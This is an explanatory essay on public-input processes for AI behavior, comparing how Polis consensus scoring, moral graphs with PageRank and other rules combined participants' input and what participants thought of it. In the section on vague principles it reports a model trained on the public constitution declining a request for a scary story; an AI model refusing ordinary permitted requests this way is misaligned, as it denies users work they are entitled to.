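# How participants judged the way their input was combined in public-input processes for AI behavior

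## What are these processes, and what does it mean to combine people's input?

In a public-input process for AI behavior, members of the public say how an AI system should behave. The organizers (researchers, companies and non-profits) then combine the answers into a single result, such as a list of principles or a ranking of proposals. AI companies and outside researchers have run these processes since 2023, mostly about chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Participants consider questions that people disagree about. OpenAI's call for grant proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), included questions about how an assistant should respond to questions about public figures' viewpoints, when it may give medical, financial or legal advice, and whom an image generator should depict when a user asks only for "a CEO."

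A developer has to settle such questions somehow, since any model that refuses one request and fulfils another already reflects an answer. OpenAI said it involved the public because no single person, company or country should dictate these decisions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) cites research showing that language models tend to reflect the values of a limited slice of society, and argues that the people a system may harm are well placed to recognize the harm. Companies also have a more practical motive. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), small teams inside large companies currently choose the values, the companies are uneasy in that role, and their choices will have to withstand outside scrutiny.

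The public's answers usually feed into a document. One kind is a constitution, a written list of principles that developers use to train or steer a model. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a language model judges which candidate answers better fit a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful," and further training favors those answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal analysis, argues that such a list suits public debate because outsiders can identify its values much more easily than those behind the many individual choices by paid raters used in an older training technique. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a longer behavior specification that contains firm rules, defaults that users can change, and worked examples. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose a change, and staff from several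 departments approve the final text. Members of the public can advise on the document but do not vote on its adoption.

### From recruitment to a finished document

The processes differ a good deal in detail but follow a common sequence. Organizers recruit people, collect their views, filter the responses, combine those that remain, and use the result.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 US adults for their Collective Constitutional AI experiment, aiming to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without that screen had attracted more junk submissions. Recruitment can affect the result. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) balanced their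 US samples against the census, but their participants were still unusually enthusiastic about AI. In the final round on medical advice, 31% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a national Pew survey. The resulting policy was supported by 87% of the excited participants and 54% of the more concerned ones. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10% lower than they measured.

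These processes elicit input in several ways. Anthropic's experiment used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on those of others. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation, then asked participants which of two values was wiser in that situation. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), Sharma, Potter and colleagues used a platform called Inclusive.AI to give 114 people voting tokens to spread over four proposed changes to a model. The choice of method limits what can be done with the input later. For example, an agree vote on Polis doesn't record how strongly someone cares about an option, as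 a token ballot does, and no formula can recover that information afterwards.

An aggregation rule is the procedure that combines many people's votes, ratings or statements into one collective result. What developers do with that result varies widely. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution, keeping the rest of the training the same. OpenAI reviewed its 2025 proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

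### The decisions around the formula

Combining people's input includes moderating their statements as well as ranking them by votes. In Anthropic's experiment, participants contributed 1,127 statements and 275 remained after moderation, so roughly three in four never reached the ranking. Many of those were duplicates, nonsense or offensive, but some were clear statements. The organizers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and a constitution could not supply one. Participants who cared about that idea could not get it into the ranking, whatever voters might have thought of it.

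The organizers then ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, a score calculated by estimating the share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement and multiplying those shares together. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, close to the median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off.

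Next, three people independently grouped similar statements to be merged and settled their differences by consensus. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four, and three about users with disabilities became one. If many people separately propose the same thing, that repetition may be evidence of how much it matters, and merging discards that evidence. Huang and colleagues argued instead that people often repeat an idea only because they have not seen the earlier version, and that leaving the copies in would give it arbitrary extra weight in training. They also gave every principle equal weight, while conceding that some probably mattered more to people than others. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This turns a requirement into a comparison between two answers, neither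 of which has to be respectful.

Other organizers had more discretion. Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn widely supported responses into 30 to 40 draft policy clauses, from which the facilitators picked 7 to 15. Experts then revised the draft. Doctors' comments led to a new clause ranking medical sources by trustworthiness, which drew 64% support in the final survey, the second-lowest of any clause in the medical policy. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, participants ranked answers rather than proposing rules, and a researcher or a reasoning model inferred what change to the Model Spec would explain the rankings. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

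Huang and colleagues list the formula, the merging and the rewording as places where researchers' own judgment can enter. Konya and colleagues warn that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage a process's legitimacy. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI in general depends on who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input becomes influence over the outcome. A participant who is asked whether "the process" was fair could be thinking of any of these things.

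### Fair on paper and fair to participants

Formal fairness is a property of a rule, so anyone can check it without interviewing participants. In an invented example with three opinion groups of equal size, 90% of each of the first two groups and 40% of the third agree with statement A, while 60% of every group agrees with statement B.

- Counting all voters together, A wins by 73% to 60%.
- Konya and colleagues score a statement by its lowest agreement in any group, *b* = min(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where each *a* is one group's share of agreement. B wins, 0.60 to 0.40.
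- Group-aware consensus multiplies the shares. A wins, 0.324 to 0.216.

The last two are bridging rules, which favor proposals with support across opposing groups over those with the most total votes, but they pick different winners. Each rests on a defensible idea of fairness. The minimum rule protects the most reluctant group, but Konya and colleagues acknowledge that this group determines the score however small it is.

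Perceived fairness is participants' judgment that the procedure treated people and their input fairly, and the only way to learn it is to ask them. Organizers sometimes move from the fairness of a design to perceived fairness. Huang and colleagues describe their method as a potential approach to a fair process because every participant had an equal ability to speak and vote. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that people who disagree about principles may still be content with the outcome of a fair procedure. But equal opportunity is a feature of the design, and a formally equal process could still leave participants discontented, so whether they were content is an empirical question.

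People's perceptions of a process can also change while the decision rule stays the same. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 181 people on workplace policies such as the minimum wage. All of them faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. The experimenters varied whether people took part in an AI-led interview and whether they could explore a display of other participants' views and experiences, but they did not vary the decision rule. The display raised perceived legitimacy. The topic was not AI behavior, so the result applies only by analogy, but it means that a high fairness score alone does not show that participants approved of the rule used to combine their input.

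Perceived legitimacy is the broader judgment that the result deserves acceptance, even from people who disagree with it. Political scientists divide legitimacy by where it comes from. Drawing on that literature, Klingefjord and colleagues say a process has input legitimacy if participants believe that organizers collected input from an appropriate group and counted it appropriately. It has output legitimacy if its outcomes compare well with those of other processes, look like good compromises among the groups concerned, and can be verified in some way. A third term, throughput legitimacy, covers whether the procedure between input and outcome is open, accountable and even-handed. When this third term is used, it includes how input is counted, and input legitimacy is mainly about who had a say.

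Sharma and colleagues' questionnaire has an item to illustrate each of input, throughput and output, although they grouped most of their items by type of democracy instead. For input, participants rated the statement "I felt all users had the right to vote." For throughput, they rated whether they found the voting method fair. For output, they rated whether decisions about the model would "reflect the needs and preferences of the user community." Someone could easily agree with the first two and doubt the third if, for instance, they expect the company to ignore the vote.

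### The OpenAI grants and the main experiments

Several of these experiments came from one funding program. In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by October 20, 2023. The call defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and decides through a transparent procedure. It listed majority voting, elected representatives and randomly selected juries as possible procedures but did not require any of them. OpenAI said the results would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being.

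OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries and that a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose the ten teams. These included the teams behind Collective Dialogues (Konya and colleagues), Inclusive.AI, and Democratic Fine-Tuning, which produced the moral graph. The minimum of 500 participants applied to a team's prototype as a whole, and a published experiment could be smaller. The Inclusive.AI study, for example, had 114 participants.

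The original call encouraged teams to measure things like participant satisfaction and shifts in polarization, and its review factors included how easy a process was to understand and trust. It did not tell teams to ask participants about the decision rule. The last column of the table shows what organizers chose to ask.

| Process | Published | Organizer | Participants | Aggregation rule | Did organizers ask about the rule? |
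|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 | Group-aware consensus with a cut-off | No survey reported; participants had a contact form |
| Collective Dialogues | 2023 | Remesh with academic and non-profit partners | 1,500 to 1,600 in each of three runs | Lowest agreement in any demographic group, then selection by facilitators | No; they asked about trust in the process and use of contributions |
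| Moral Graph Elicitation | 2024 | Meaning Alignment Institute | 500 | Moral graph: a network whose arrows record which value participants judged wiser in a context | Indirectly; they asked whether the final graph was fair |
| Inclusive.AI | 2024 | Researchers at Penn State, Illinois and Berkeley | 114 | Quadratic voting (votes equal the square root of tokens spent) or weighted voting (one vote per token) | Yes; they asked whether the voting method was fair |
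| Collective alignment | 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 | Rankings that researchers and a model turned into proposals for internal review | No question reported |

The forums run with Meta and other companies do not fit these columns well. They use Deliberative Polling, which surveys a representative sample of people before and after they are briefed and hold moderated small-group discussions. The method mainly measures how opinions change, and it needs no formula for picking winning statements.

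## What did the collective constitution experiment learn about how its participants saw the combining step?

The Collective Constitutional AI experiment revealed very little about how participants saw the combining step, because its organizers, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, published no survey of what participants thought of it. The experiment did leave a detailed record of how about a thousand Americans voted on rules for a chatbot, and the organizers were unusually open about how they turned those votes into a constitution. The evidence on perceived fairness therefore consists of the design, one remark about a feedback form, an inference from the voting data, and later studies of other people's answers to related questions.

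### What participants did and saw

The website invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Huang and colleagues, the instructions said that the exercise would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that the AI researchers running it wanted their system to behave in line with the public's values. Participants then voted on one another's statements through a modified version of Polis. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense.

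The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that figure matches the average number of votes for each of the 1,127 submitted statements. Moderation left 275 statements, so the average participant voted on at most about one in seven of them.

The organizers wrote 21 seed statements so the first participants would have something to vote on. They adapted seven from Anthropic's existing constitution and tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, including one on free speech and one on the needs of marginalized communities. They doubt the seeds affected the outcome much, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

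Huang and colleagues describe no step after the vote in which participants saw the ranking, approved the merged wording or ratified the finished constitution. Their account of the instructions also mentions no explanation of the scoring formula. Participants could not have known the cut-off in advance, because the organizers derived it from the votes.

### How the score ranked statements

After removing invalid participants and comments from the data, the organizers used Polis's standard method to find opinion groups. A statistical technique called principal components analysis reduces everyone's votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups, and in this case it found two. The group-aware consensus score of a statement *s* is

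GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), taken over every group *g* in *G*,

where *G* is the set of opinion groups and P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* votes "agree" on the statement. Polis has to estimate this because many members of a group never vote on a given statement. A pass lowers the score just as a disagreement does, since neither is an agreement. Scores can run from 0 to 1, and in this experiment they ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64.

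Suppose that one opinion group has 700 members and the other has 300, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 700 | Agree in group of 300 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (630 people) | 20% (60 people) | 69% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| B | 68% (476 people) | 68% (204 people) | 68% | 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.46 |

A majority count puts A ahead by ten people, but group-aware consensus puts B ahead by a wide margin because most of the smaller group does not support A. Huang and colleagues chose this score partly to protect against the "tyranny of the majority." The score doesn't depend on group size, so 300 people carry as much weight as 700. The formula can't settle whether that is fair. A member of the smaller group might think so, while a member of the larger one might object that each of their votes now counts for less.

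Neither statement would have reached the constitution. To meet the cut-off of 0.723, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. Even a statement with unanimous support in one group needed 72.3% in the other, so every statement that passed had the support of a large majority in both.

Other descriptions of the rule have been looser. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority." Every statement that got in did have majority support, but a majority was far from enough. In Anthropic's blog post of October 2023, Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli wrote that the organizers kept statements that passed "a threshold of consensus within both groups." The formula works slightly differently. A statement with 84% support in each group scores 0.706 and misses the cut-off, while one with 98% support in one group and 74% in the other scores 0.725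 and passes. A participant who had read only the blog post could reasonably have expected the opposite result.

### Where the organizers doubted their own choices

The organizers were least sure about removing duplicate statements. In the blog post, they say that keeping them would, in some sense, have "better preserved majority opinions." They removed them to avoid giving them arbitrary extra weight, and because they did not know how Constitutional AI training would handle a long, repetitive constitution. They debated the choice and remained unsure whether they had struck the right balance between representing public opinion and making the training work.

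The merging also left plenty of repetition. Thirteen statements about reliability and honesty became eight. The final list of 75 principles, printed in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), still has one principle favoring the response that is "as truthful as possible," another favoring one that is honest and close to the truth, and a third favoring truthful and honest information. Honesty therefore kept some of its extra weight in training, but how much depended on how the editors grouped the statements, not on how many people had raised it.

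Merging also produced sentences that nobody had voted on. Participants voted separately on whether the AI should avoid saying racist or sexist things, encouraging racism, and discriminating on race or sexual preference. The constitution combines all three in one principle. *C3AI* (2025), a paper by other researchers that presents a method for writing and evaluating AI constitutions, left the public constitution out of its final pool of items, describing it as researchers' modification of the crowdsourced statements. It instead kept 40 of the original statements, the 20 that participants agreed with most and the 20 they disagreed with most.

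The organizers set the cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so whether a mid-ranked statement got in depended partly on how much Anthropic's staff had written earlier. They did this to make the training more likely to succeed, but that technical reason probably would not satisfy someone whose statement scored 0.71.

Huang and colleagues mention alternatives, such as matching the number of principles instead of the number of ideas. Another was to keep every statement and use each statement's score to set how often it influenced training. This would have removed the need for a cut-off, but it would also have included statements that most people rejected.

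The rule also excluded two opposing statements because neither had enough support across the two groups. One said that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other said that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both were seed statements that the organizers had supplied, although they report the pair as an example of conflicting public statements. The final list includes one principle that favors the common good and another that favors respect for human autonomy, but it does not rank them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

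Some participants might think this result is fair, since neither side imposed its priority on the other. Others might feel that the process avoided the question they cared about most. The votes can't show which reaction participants had, because people voted on the statements, not on what should happen when the statements conflict.

Most of the other controversial seeds are also missing from the final constitution. Of the eight seeds tagged "potentially controversial", only the one on conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart there, compared with nine of the 13 untagged seeds. The missing ones include the statements on free speech, historical injustice, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. Some of these may have been unpopular with everyone, so the comparison does not prove that division between the groups removed them. Either way, the final list gives a poor picture of what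 participants disagreed about.

### What participants said about it

Participants could use a contact form to ask questions or give feedback. Huang and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they provided it in case anyone had a negative experience, and that they "did not receive this sort of feedback." That is the only published evidence of how participants felt about the exercise.

Feedback from the form is weak evidence of how participants saw the combining step. "Collective Constitutional AI" does not report how many people used the form, and people who are mildly dissatisfied with an online task often just leave. More importantly, the form was part of the voting website, and the organizers selected, merged and reworded the statements after the voting had finished. Participants could use the form to complain about a confusing page or an offensive statement, but not about the constitution,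 which had not yet been written.

Participants may not have known what happened to their contributions. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations on many subjects, notes that the platform does not tell people whether a moderator accepted or rejected their statement. If Anthropic's modified version worked the same way, most of the people who wrote the 852 statements that never reached the ranking had no particular reason to complain.

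The paper's appendices contain no question about fairness either. They reproduce two screening questions, about which topics people had discussed and which news they had read, along with screenshots of the website, the seed statements, the merging decisions, both constitutions and sample answers from the models. Crowdworkers recruited through another company did compare the two trained models, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models, but they judged which answers were more helpful or harmless and were not asked about the constitution or how it was made.

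The organizers' public statements relied on evidence other than participants' views of the combining step. In its announcement, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wrote "We'd call this a success!" after reporting that the publicly trained model showed less stereotype bias and performed about as well as the baseline on other tests. In a December 2023 policy memo, Anthropic said that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. Publishing the principles and the data supports the claim about transparency, but only the participants could have said whether they felt represented.

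### Does low polarization mean that people will accept the result?

Huang and colleagues do make one argument about acceptance. They found relatively little polarization in the votes and concluded that this "bodes well" for the process, because it lowers the risk that subgroups who feel poorly represented will reject the principles. This is a prediction about perceived legitimacy, and it rests on a measure called the polarization index:

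PI = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

Participants agreed on most of the statements they saw. The index is 1 when equal numbers support and oppose a statement, and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median across the statements was 0.25, or 0.23 after adjusting for passes. With no passes, a statement that 87.5% support and 12.5% oppose has an index of 0.25.

The index pools all the voters, so it can miss the subgroups whose reaction it is meant to help predict. For example, if 95% of a group of 900 people agree with a statement and only 5% of a group of 100 do, overall support is 86%. If everyone else disagrees, the index is 0.28, close to the experiment's median, even though the smaller group rejects the statement almost unanimously. Group-aware consensus catches this case, giving the statement a score of about 0.05. For the statements that reached the constitution, the cut-off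 is therefore better evidence than the index, because it shows that neither of the two opinion groups voted against any of them.

That is more reassuring if the two groups captured the divisions that mattered. Polis always reports between two and five groups, and in Gelauff's collection, 85 of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups had two, so finding two doesn't show that opinion was simple. A small faction that disagrees with both groups will still end up in one of them, where the other members can outvote it. If the algorithm gave that faction its own group, the faction's low agreement would sharply lower the score.

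The number of groups can also depend on technical details. Gelauff recalculated the grouping from the final votes, without the intermediate steps that Polis carries forward during voting. The number of groups stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in nine. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. The exported data alone are not enough to reproduce Polis's exported groups. Huang and colleagues published their data and calculations, so outsiders can at least rerun their analysis with three or four groups.

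The researchers did not break the votes down by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of appearing to speak for particular communities. The recruitment company also could not supply participants' race. These reasons are understandable, but without a breakdown we can't tell whether, say, older or poorer participants rejected principles that both opinion groups had accepted.

High agreement is also common on Polis generally. Among 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, Gelauff found that 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. This measure is looser than the polarization index, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that high agreement may not be specific to AI. Polis also tends to show people statements that others have agreed with. Under the formula used from 2018 to early 2025, a statement with ten agreements and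 no disagreements got 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreements, all else equal. This weighting does not change the share of people who agree with a given statement, but it may make the exercise look more harmonious to participants.

Some of the agreement may have come from vagueness. The final list includes principles favoring the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable," which few people would oppose. Huang and colleagues recognize that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. In one of their examples, the researchers asked for a very scary story about death. The model trained on the public constitution, which favors the response that is "least scary," declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution began telling one. Someone could easily have agreed that an AI should not be scary without wanting it to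 refuse that request.

The voting data are evidence that neither opinion group was likely to reject the individual principles on the list. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would feel unrepresented, because that feeling may depend on what the organizers left out and on the list as a whole, which participants never saw.

### What later experiments asked

A later study suggests that people can judge a constitution quite differently from how they judge its parts. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that uses a language model to extract principles from two existing collections of text. One contains people's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and the other contains their general descriptions of how AI should behave. Software groups similar principles, and the method selects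 ten. The researchers compared the resulting constitution with one from an earlier method, which infers principles from people's choices between answers without using their reasons.

Of the 101 people recruited, 51 compared the two complete constitutions. Forty of them preferred the new one for governing AI behavior across the US population, and ten preferred the older one. When asked which a pluralistic community could reasonably accept, 25 rated the new one higher, ten rated the older one higher and 16 rated them equally.

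The other 50 people rated individual principles without seeing the complete lists, and the advantage disappeared. Principles from the older constitution scored higher on fairness, meaning whether a principle treats everyone affected equally and without bias (4.33 out of 5, against 4.08). Fairness was the only one of seven qualities on which the two sets differed significantly. The samples are too small to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the contrast still matters for Anthropic's experiment, where the organizers had only votes on individual statements.

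The survey does not fill the gap that Anthropic left, though. Its respondents judged the fairness of the principles rather than the procedure, and since they had not supplied the input, they could not say whether the method had treated their own views fairly. The two constitutions also drew on different source material, so the selection method alone cannot explain people's preference. Bell and colleagues say that their scores do not count as public support, since the people behind the data never saw the principles, and that developers should check a constitution with the people concerned before using it.

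In an MIT thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (2024), Naveen Venkat compared Polis's usual summary of a discussion with summaries from two other algorithms, using a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample. One algorithm drew on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and aimed to cover all perspectives. The other drew on a formal theory of argument and aimed to keep the comments within each perspective consistent. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and Venkat found that the social-choice algorithm consistently did better than Polis's method.

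This is the most direct sign in these studies that changing the algorithm can change how represented people feel. But it concerns short summaries of a discussion, whereas Anthropic used Polis to produce a long list of top-ranked statements. People might also feel represented by a summary without finding the procedure fair.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) did ask participants about fairness in a much larger study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, though it concerned a budget rather than a constitution. The study had 746 people take part in three processes for dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. In one, they discussed the budget directly with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them, considered mock interviews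 with the other personas, and wrote the budget.

Most people preferred taking part directly, followed by having an agent, then giving input to the single model. The agent process closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single model and direct discussion, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction. So the same people gave different fairness ratings to different ways of turning their input into a result. But the processes also differed in how much people could say for themselves and whether anyone argued back, so the differences in ratings can't be attributed to the aggregation rule alone.

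Those ratings could also miss unfairness that shows up across many discussions but is hard for a participant to notice in just one. In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that a persona had more influence on the final budget if it told its agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative.

None of these later studies revisited the vote Anthropic had held. Klingefjord and colleagues came closer by repeating the Polis exercise, with a participant survey, to compare it with their moral graph.

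## Did people find a moral graph fairer than a Polis vote?

Participants who helped build the moral graph rated their process higher than Polis participants rated theirs on every question the organizers compared. Most also thought their own contribution had ended up in a fair place. But the two groups had very different experiences before anyone combined their input, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the moral graph is a fairer aggregation rule.

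### From a conversation to a graph

In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* presented the project under its original name, as an alternative to Constitutional AI. Klingefjord and colleagues call the process Moral Graph Elicitation in their 2024 paper. They designed it partly because they thought Polis statements were too vague, since two people who agree that "The AI should be fun" may want different things.

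They wanted to collect values instead. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Suppose you're choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. Wanting a place that suits an intimate conversation counts as a value because it reflects something you care about in friendship.

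Each of the 500 participants picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider when responding. If participants answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked them to share a personal story or describe someone they admired. It continued until it could list what they pay attention to when making such a choice. It put this list on a "values card" with a title and a short summary, which participants could ask it to change. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

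In the moral graph experiment, software began combining participants' input during the interview. It checked each new card against the existing ones, and if a language model classified two as expressing the same value, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it fit. Later, 95% said that the merged card represented them well. The process reduced everyone's contributions to 85 values. Anthropic's organizers, by contrast, had merged statements by hand after the vote, when participants could no longer object.

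Participants then compared values using stories written by GPT-4, each about a fictional person who used to follow one value and now followed another. They said whether that person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that context. If a majority agreed, the organizers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

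The finished graph had 100 arrows. Each participant judged three stories, for a total of at most 1,500 judgments, or an average of at most 15 per arrow.

An earlier report on the same project, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), describes a stricter rule. The organizers discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Disagreement about direction eliminated only two of 71 candidate arrows.

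### How PageRank finds the winning values

To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a formula originally developed for ranking web pages. A web page scores well if other high-scoring pages link to it. In a moral graph, arrows take the place of links. In its standard form, the score of a value *v* is

PR(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*u*)/*L*(*u*),

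where the sum runs over every value *u* with an arrow pointing to *v*. *N* is the number of values, *L*(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85.

The 2023 report describes a chain of three values that can serve as an example. Participants thought it was wiser for ChatGPT to help people explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and wiser still to help them think critically about those viewpoints. Suppose that 12 people made the first judgment and eight made the second, and that nobody compared the first value with the third. (These vote counts are invented.)

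| Value | Direct votes as the wiser value | PageRank score, scaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|
| List viewpoints | 0 | 0.18 |
| Explore options | 12 | 0.34 |
| Think critically | 8 | 0.47 |

"Explore options" wins a direct count, but "think critically" wins under PageRank. "List viewpoints" gets only the minimum score because no arrow points to it, and 85% of that score goes to "explore options." In turn, 85% of the larger score for "explore options" goes to "think critically." The 12 people who preferred exploring to listing therefore raised the score of "think critically," which they never judged. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, instead of asking everyone to vote for a candidate.

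How fair this is to the 12 depends on whether they would accept the second step. Some might think exploring options is the best approach and critical thinking is the wrong thing to offer someone in distress. The method assumes that judgments of wisdom carry over from one step to the next, but its designers say they have evidence for only one step.

The two rules also gave different results in the real data. In the 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy," which appeared in 22%. As the organizers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that people can use a graph to find expertise without deciding in advance who the experts are.

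That is only one value in one scenario, but it shows two rules treating the same input differently. The published results don't include participants' opinions on which ranking was fairer. People might prefer PageRank if they think relevant experience should count for more, or the direct count if they want each person's judgment to count equally.

### The case for keeping losing values in the result

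Klingefjord and colleagues object to averages, majority votes and bridging for much the same reason. They argue that people's values depend on their circumstances and improve as they learn, so choosing the most common or widely shared value yields "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

The moral graph paper also argues that its method is fairer than a direct vote, in which only the winning votes contribute directly to the final result. In a moral graph, a losing value stays in the graph, with an arrow to a value that other participants considered wiser. The person who contributed it can see what happened to it and may recognize their own concern in the value chosen over it. In Anthropic's experiment, someone whose statement just missed the cut-off got no such explanation.

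I think this advantage is real but overstated. Organizers of a Polis vote can also publish the losing statements and their scores, as Anthropic did. But Polis results don't include a claim about how a losing statement relates to a winning one.

Being in the graph also does not guarantee a value much influence on the model. The paper outlines two ways to use a graph in training. In one, raters judge the model's answers against the highest-ranking value for the context, so a losing value affects training only through the support it passed along. In the other, the model learns from answers based on all the relevant values, ranked by the values' positions in the graph, so the losing values would supply examples of less preferred answers.

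The rule also avoids some of the hardest cases. When the organizers could not resolve a conflict between two values, which happened about 4% of the time, they left it out of the graph and made no recommendation. For conflicts over who wins and who loses, they suggest separate personalized models or another method, such as voting. This may be a sensible way to handle deep disagreement, but it also meant that nobody had to accept a ruling against them on those points before judging whether the result was fair.

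### What the survey found

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, recruited the same way as the moral graph sample to represent the US population. One replicated the Anthropic experiment, with the same invitation and 25 of its opening statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the question about abortion, using 25 moral graph participants' first replies to the chatbot as opening statements.

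All participants answered follow-up questions on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. The moral graph scored higher than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. According to the paper, moral graph participants were more likely to believe that their submission captured what they cared about, to trust the process, and to think their contribution would be properly placed in the result. The table gives the moral graph's figures from both reports.

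| What moral graph participants said | Share | Part of the process |
|---|---|---|
| They felt well represented by the process | 89.1% | Mostly the interview and card, if the wording matches a related question |
| The merged card represented them well | 95% | Merging similar values |
| The process clarified their thinking | 71% | Interview and stories |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% | Seeing others' values |
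| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% | Seeing others' values |
| Their value ended up in a fair position | 89% | Arrows next to their value |

Only the second and last rows deal directly with how the organizers combined people's input. The 89.1% may come from a question the researchers use elsewhere in the paper to measure how well represented people felt: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" If so, it mainly shows that the chatbot had understood people. Someone who felt understood could still object to what the organizers did with their answers.

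Ratings were high among both Republicans and Democrats. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that both groups said they would trust the process to produce a wise version of ChatGPT, and that Republicans were especially positive. Klingefjord and colleagues also found no correlation between how ideological someone's first message was and how well represented they felt. This is evidence against the worry that people with strong political views would feel the chatbot had talked them out of their position.

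### What does the 89% measure?

The 89% figure comes closest to measuring how participants judged the combining step, but the researchers describe it in several ways. According to the paper's abstract, participants "thought the final moral graph was fair," even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. The results section describes a narrower judgment, in which participants saw their own value and two of its neighbors, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and said whether their value had ended up in a fair position.

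An appendix cites the same result for a third claim, that people with a "less wise" value endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own in 89% of cases when the researchers asked them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, goes further still, saying that 89% found "both the process and the output" fair.

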